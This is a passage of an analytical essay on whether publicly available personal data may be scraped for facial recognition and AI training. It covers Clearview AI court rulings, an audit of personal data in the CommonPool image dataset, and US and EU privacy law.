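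Calling for a ban goes much further than asking people to say what they mean by "public". A ban also has a drawback, because the trial judge in the American class action against Clearview noted that the company's database had helped to solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people. Someone could accept everything in the 2019 article and still prefer to let police search for faces with a warrant.

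### Is a faceprint free speech?

Clearview defends itself partly on free-speech grounds. It says it gathers pictures that people have already published and tells customers where they appeared, much as a search engine does.

The American Civil Liberties Union tested this defense by suing Clearview in Illinois, where the Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints. In August 2021, a state trial judge refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that Clearview's work had some claim to First Amendment protection, but found that Illinois could still require consent. Because the law protects faceprints rather than photographs, it matters much less whether a photograph was public. The parties settled in May 2022, before an appeals court could review her reasoning. Clearview agreed not to give private parties access to its database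 unless it complied with the Illinois law, and to let Illinois residents opt out.

Canadian courts have had to deal with the word "public" more directly because privacy laws there exempt publicly available information from the usual requirement of consent. In May 2025 an Alberta judge, Justice Feasby, upheld the privacy commissioner's view that the province's exemption covered traditional publications such as books and newspapers but not social media, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. He then held that such a narrow exemption violated freedom of expression. Dentons, another law firm, explains that scraping can count as protected expression in Alberta when it is part of a process that ultimately conveys meaning. Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, reads the decision as now allowing ordinary search engines to use what people have made publicly available about themselves.

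Clearview won the argument about what "publicly available" could constitutionally mean, but it still lost the case. Torys' *Clearview in the Alberta courts* (2025) reports that the judge read down the restrictive wording but refused to quash the commissioner's order against the company. Alberta's law also requires an organization to have a reasonable purpose for using personal information, and the judge upheld the commissioner's finding that Clearview did not have one. This is close to what Hartzog wants, because deciding that the photographs were public did not settle what Clearview could do with them.

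British Columbia's Court of Appeal reached a similar result in February 2026 without changing the exemption. Iyer held that the commissioner had reasonably excluded social media, because the regulation's examples are magazines, books and newspapers, whose readers do not write most of the content. She didn't rule on the free-expression argument because she saw no ambiguity in the regulation for it to resolve. The court also accepted the commissioner's reasons for finding Clearview's purpose unreasonable. One was that people had posted their pictures for purposes unrelated to police searches. Another was that the database exposed a great many people to misidentification or a data breach, though most of them would never have anything to do with a crime. Clearview had argued that the police, not Clearview, caused any harm to the people it identified.

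Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada in April 2026 to hear an appeal. As of early June, the court's online docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) listed no decision on that request.

### Rulings that leave the question open

The British case has so far been about jurisdiction. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice over its scraping of UK residents' images, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the commissioner lacked the power to do so, and a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal listed the case for October 19 to 21, 2026.

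Rijo (2026) explains in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that British data protection law applies to a foreign company if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behavior of people in the UK. The Court of Appeal must therefore decide whether Clearview monitors people itself, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign governments takes that work outside the law. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. Even if the commissioner wins, a tribunal still has to hear Clearview's challenge to the fine itself, as the law firm A&O Shearman pointed out after the 2025 ruling.

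On July 13, 2026, a US federal appeals court threw out a nationwide class settlement with Clearview because of how the lawyers had divided the payout. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so it had offered the class a payout equivalent to a 23 percent stake in the company, which the trial court valued at about $52 million. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the settlement, residents of California, New York and Virginia five each, and everyone else one. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, objected that everyone who had approved the deal for the class belonged to one of the favored states, so nobody had bargained solely for the people who would get one share. He did not call the ratios themselves unfair.

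The court did not decide whether Clearview may use public photographs. But when Hamilton assessed the strength of the claims for settlement purposes, he called the nationwide unjust enrichment claim speculative. He observed that the plaintiffs had accused the company only of scraping and analyzing photographs "already posted and publicly available on the internet", not of hacking or trickery. He had other reasons to doubt the claim, including the differences between state laws. Still, he treated the claims of Illinois residents as the strongest in the case, and those were the claims backed by a statute that protects a faceprint even when the photograph is public.

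## May AI developers use personal data because it is public?

AI developers usually offer the same defense as Clearview. OpenAI has said that the data it scrapes is publicly available, and Google's privacy policy lets the company use "publicly available information to help train Google's AI models". *The Public Information Fallacy* does not discuss AI training, but Hartzog later did so with Daniel Solove in *The Great Scrape* (2025). They repeat the 2019 article's three conceptions of "public" and conclude that public availability should not give scrapers "a free pass".

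Solove and Hartzog also argue that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly all the principles behind modern privacy laws, a claim the earlier article doesn't make. Under these principles, which date from the 1970s, an organization gets people's consent where it needs to, states its purpose in advance, collects only the data that purpose requires, and deletes data on request. Developers who scrape the web for training data usually don't ask for consent. Their purpose can be as vague as building a better model, which gives them no reason to leave anything out. And people can't ask a company to delete data they don't know it has. Solove and Hartzog add that a company that gets data from a website by contract usually has to protect it, while a company that takes the same data without a contract avoids those duties.

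Their claim that "no aspect of scraping" fits privacy principles is too strong. A reporter could scrape a few hundred landlords' listings to test for discrimination, keep the file secure and delete it after publishing the story. She would not have anyone's consent, but she would have a specific purpose and collect only the data she needed for it. The claim fits bulk collection for AI much better. Even there, a conflict with privacy principles doesn't make scraping illegal, because many American privacy statutes exempt public data.

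### From a family blog to a model

Suppose the daughter with the family blog posted her hospital photograph in 2019 with the caption "Dad, day three after the bypass". A cousin's page links to the blog. A bot from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, follows the link and saves the blog page.

Researchers later used Common Crawl's archives from 2014 to 2022 to build DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images for training AI models, which they released in April 2023. They extracted each image's web address and caption, downloaded the pictures, filtered out sexual and toxic material, and ran software to detect faces. They then published a table of the addresses and captions, without the pictures. Anyone who wants the pictures runs a script that downloads each one from its original site and blurs the detected faces unless the user turns blurring off. A developer can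 then train a model on the pictures and captions, and the model's users can generate new pictures with it.

If the daughter deletes her photograph, the script can no longer fetch it. But the caption about her father's bypass stays in the table, and everyone who downloaded the photograph still has it.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much personal data the filters missed. In April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, a thousandth of the whole set. More than a fifth of the links no longer worked. A keyword search for résumés and cover letters found 3,634 pictures that they could still download, of which 805 showed legible documents that were not obvious fakes. The researchers then searched for the people in these documents, counting a match when a LinkedIn profile or news story shared the name and at least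 three other details. They matched 168 résumés, from which they estimate that the full set contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés.

To test the blurring, they ran a second face detector on 100,000 random pictures and examined the 1,445 in which only the second detector had found a face. Of these, 854 showed real people. At that rate, the blurring would have missed faces in about 109 million of the 12.8 billion pictures (the researchers give a range of 100 to 119 million). Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels, so many would be hard to recognize.

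The résumés are also a mixed case. People write résumés to be found, but they write them for employers, and some of these listed disabilities, ID numbers or children's birth dates. Bing and Pinterest image servers hosted 107 of the 168, so the people described may not have put them there. The use of other items in the sample is harder to defend. These included passports, Social Security numbers, credit cards with their security codes, and a picture of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition.

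CommonPool's creators warned that it very probably contained sensitive data and meant it for academic research. But its license also permits commercial use, and users had downloaded it and its smaller versions 2.2 million times. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any popular commercial model was trained on it, because companies often don't disclose their training data.

Collecting the father's photograph can harm him before anyone trains a model. More people hold copies, any of them could leak it, and his daughter can no longer take it back. Hartzog's 2019 argument applies directly because the developer justifies copying the photograph on the grounds that it was public. The developer would have to explain why access by anyone with the address is enough to justify copying it, when only about a dozen people had seen it.

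A model may also memorize the photograph and reproduce it. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers got image generators to produce more than a thousand near-copies of training pictures. Models are much more likely to memorize pictures that appear many times in the training data, so a résumé copied across several image hosts is at greater risk than a photograph posted once on a small blog. If a model reproduced the father's picture for a stranger, he would lose the obscurity that Hartzog wants courts to consider. Unless that happens, training does not make him any easier to find, whereas Clearview builds its database so that customers can find individuals.

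However, a training set can also be used as a search tool. The makers of LAION-5B, an earlier set of five billion images, offered software for searching it by text so that people could find and remove their own pictures, but strangers could use it too. When someone found their medical records in the set, one of LAION's authors replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

The 2019 argument is least helpful on inference. An insurer might give a model the daughter's posts about low-salt recipes and Tuesday trips to a clinic, and ask what is wrong with her father. The model could guess heart disease even if it had never trained on his photograph. Nobody had made that diagnosis public in any of Hartzog's senses, so the insurer could defend using it only by saying that the posts were public. Hartzog's argument gives a reason to question that defense, but a rule against inferring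 illnesses would protect the father more directly than a better definition of "public".

### What American law exempts

California's consumer privacy act gives residents rights over their personal information, but excludes information that is "publicly available". That includes government records and anything a business "has a reasonable basis to believe is lawfully made available to the general public" by the consumer or through "widely distributed media". It also includes information passed on by someone the consumer told, if the consumer had not restricted it to a specific audience. The act separately exempts truthful, lawfully obtained information on matters of public concern.

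Nearly all of Hartzog's meanings appear in that list. Government records fit the meaning "designated as public", "widely distributed" suggests widely known, and "public concern" is the test of interest to society. The clause about consumers publishing their own information is closest to free accessibility, although it requires considering who released the information and for whom. The clause about passing information on comes close to "not private", because it treats information as public unless the consumer took steps to limit it.

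That last clause could cover the hospital photograph. The father let his daughter take it and did not specify an audience, so a business could argue that the picture became publicly available when she posted it.

Hong and colleagues argue that companies that scrape indiscriminately cannot rely on the exemption. A bot that copies billions of pages can't distinguish a post meant for the world from one meant for a dozen relatives, so the company has no "reasonable basis" for believing that the person made it public. This is a good reading of the phrase, but a company could reply that a page with no password gives it a reasonable basis, and a court might agree. Hong and colleagues also suggest that data can lose the exemption when a company uses it for a purpose other than the one it was published for. The act no longer contains such a condition. Its 2018 version had one for government records,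 but the legislature removed it the following year.

Under the act, biometric information collected without a consumer's knowledge does not count as publicly available. A 2024 amendment added that personal information can exist inside AI systems capable of outputting it, which matters when a model has memorized such information. Solove and Hartzog wanted more, and praised a proposal to exclude information gathered by "automated mass data extraction techniques" from the exemption, but the act does not contain that wording.

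The SECURE Data Act, a federal bill introduced in April 2026, would also exempt public information. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* describes the exemption as broad and its definition as consistent with many state laws. Consumer Reports objects that the exemption covers any data a person has not explicitly restricted. Another clause may matter more to AI developers. According to EFF, a digital rights group, it provides that nothing in the bill restricts companies from using people's data to "develop" or "improve" a new technology.

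Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means its time for another round of federal privacy*, points out that the bill would also override many state privacy laws. States might then be unable to adopt the stricter definitions that Solove and Hartzog want. The bill was still pending in a House committee at the end of August 2026, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026).

### What European law allows

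The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has no general exemption for public information. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data even if it is on a public web page, and a developer needs one of six legal bases to use it. Asking billions of people for consent is impractical, so developers mostly rely on "legitimate interests". This basis lets an organization use personal data that it needs for a lawful aim, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh that aim.

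Solove and Hartzog doubt that AI training fits the legitimate-interest basis for using personal data. They cite the Dutch privacy regulator, which said that scraping personal data is almost always illegal and that making money is not in itself a legitimate interest. In October 2024, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models that December. It accepted that developers may be able to rely on legitimate interests, but said that regulators must look at each case. Regulators should consider, among other things, what people could reasonably have expected, given whether the data was publicly available, which site it came from, the privacy settings there, and whether people knew the data was online at all. Hartzog would have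 courts treat public information in a similar way, as the start of an inquiry into what people were relying on. The Board also said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data from it.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, Germany, refused a consumer organization's request for an emergency order to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. After the quick review that such cases allow, the court applied the legitimate interests test and found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It counted in Meta's favor that the company had told users about the plan and let them object or make their posts private, and that search engines could already find the posts.

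Those safeguards work best for people with accounts. If the daughter had posted her photograph publicly on Facebook, Meta would have notified her, but not her father if he had never joined. A start-up that scrapes the open web has no list of users to notify. A test that gives weight to notice and a chance to object may therefore favor companies that already have their users' posts.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing into the regulation that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI. The proposal kept the balancing test and gave people an unconditional right to object. It also made some allowance for sensitive data that remained in a training set after a developer had tried to keep it out. The right to object will not help the father much, though, if he doesn't know his picture is in a training set.

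### The case for open access

American courts have heard many disputes about scraping, but the people whose data is scraped are rarely represented. hiQ Labs, a data analytics company, scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might quit. LinkedIn told it to stop, and hiQ sued. In 2022 a federal appeals court held, at a preliminary stage, that scraping pages open to anyone probably does not violate the federal anti-hacking law. The court worried that if companies like LinkedIn could decide who may use public profiles, they might create "information monopolies".

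LinkedIn pointed out that more than 50 million members had used a setting that kept their contacts from being notified when they changed their profiles. That is some evidence that people with public profiles still didn't want their bosses to know they were looking for work. The court thought they might have had other reasons for using the setting, and found that whatever privacy interest they had did not outweigh hiQ's interest in staying in business. Later that year, the trial judge ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. The workers' privacy decided neither the dispute over access nor the contract claim.

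The same judge decided *Meta v. Bright Data* in January 2024. Meta had once hired Bright Data to scrape data for it, then sued it for scraping Facebook and Instagram. Meta lost its contract claim because its terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out.

There is still a serious argument for allowing scraping. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which criticized the SECURE Data Act, has argued that scraping is "simply machine-automated web browsing". Search engines depend on scraping. The journalist Julia Angwin says reporters need large quantities of public data to investigate technology companies. Google said a lawsuit against it over scraping would "take a sledgehammer" to "the very idea of generative AI". OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wants its models "to learn about the world, not private individuals", and that it removes personal information from training data where feasible.

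OpenAI's statement answers part of the complaint about memorization, but not the complaint about collection, since a company must copy personal data before removing it. Solove and Hartzog respond to the comparison with browsing by arguing that scale changes the risk, because nobody could have built Clearview's database by hand. The argument about research is harder to answer. Hong and colleagues, who could audit CommonPool only because its creators had published it, acknowledge that their findings might encourage developers to be more secretive.

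Given these benefits, Solove and Hartzog reject a ban on scraping. They think it would cripple search, journalism and research, and strengthen the largest platforms, which could still train models on their own users' data while smaller rivals lacked such data. If only some countries banned scraping, models might also learn too little about people in those countries.

Instead, Solove and Hartzog want the law to treat the scraping of personal data as surveillance, meaning systematic attention to people's details for purposes such as influencing or managing them. This description fits Clearview, and probably hiQ, better than it fits a developer that collects the father's photograph along with billions of others and has no interest in him. They would also require websites to protect against scraping as part of their duty to keep data secure, for example by limiting how many pages a visitor can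 open and blocking suspicious bots. That could protect users from strangers, but it would also give platforms a good excuse to keep out reporters and competitors. To partly address this, they would let websites use their own data for harmless purposes if the websites also allow others to collect it in the public interest.

Solove and Hartzog's main proposal is that anyone who scrapes personal data on a large scale should first have to show that the scraping serves the public interest. The scraper could make a profit, but the benefits to society would have to outweigh the risks and be at least in proportion to what the scraper gains. They say "workplace efficiencies" should not qualify. This test would work reasonably well for a study of housing discrimination, whose purpose is clear from the start. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which one customer may use to write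 marketing emails and another to look for a new drug. Solove and Hartzog leave lawmakers to decide which kinds of scraping pass, so it is unclear whether a company could train such a model under their rule.
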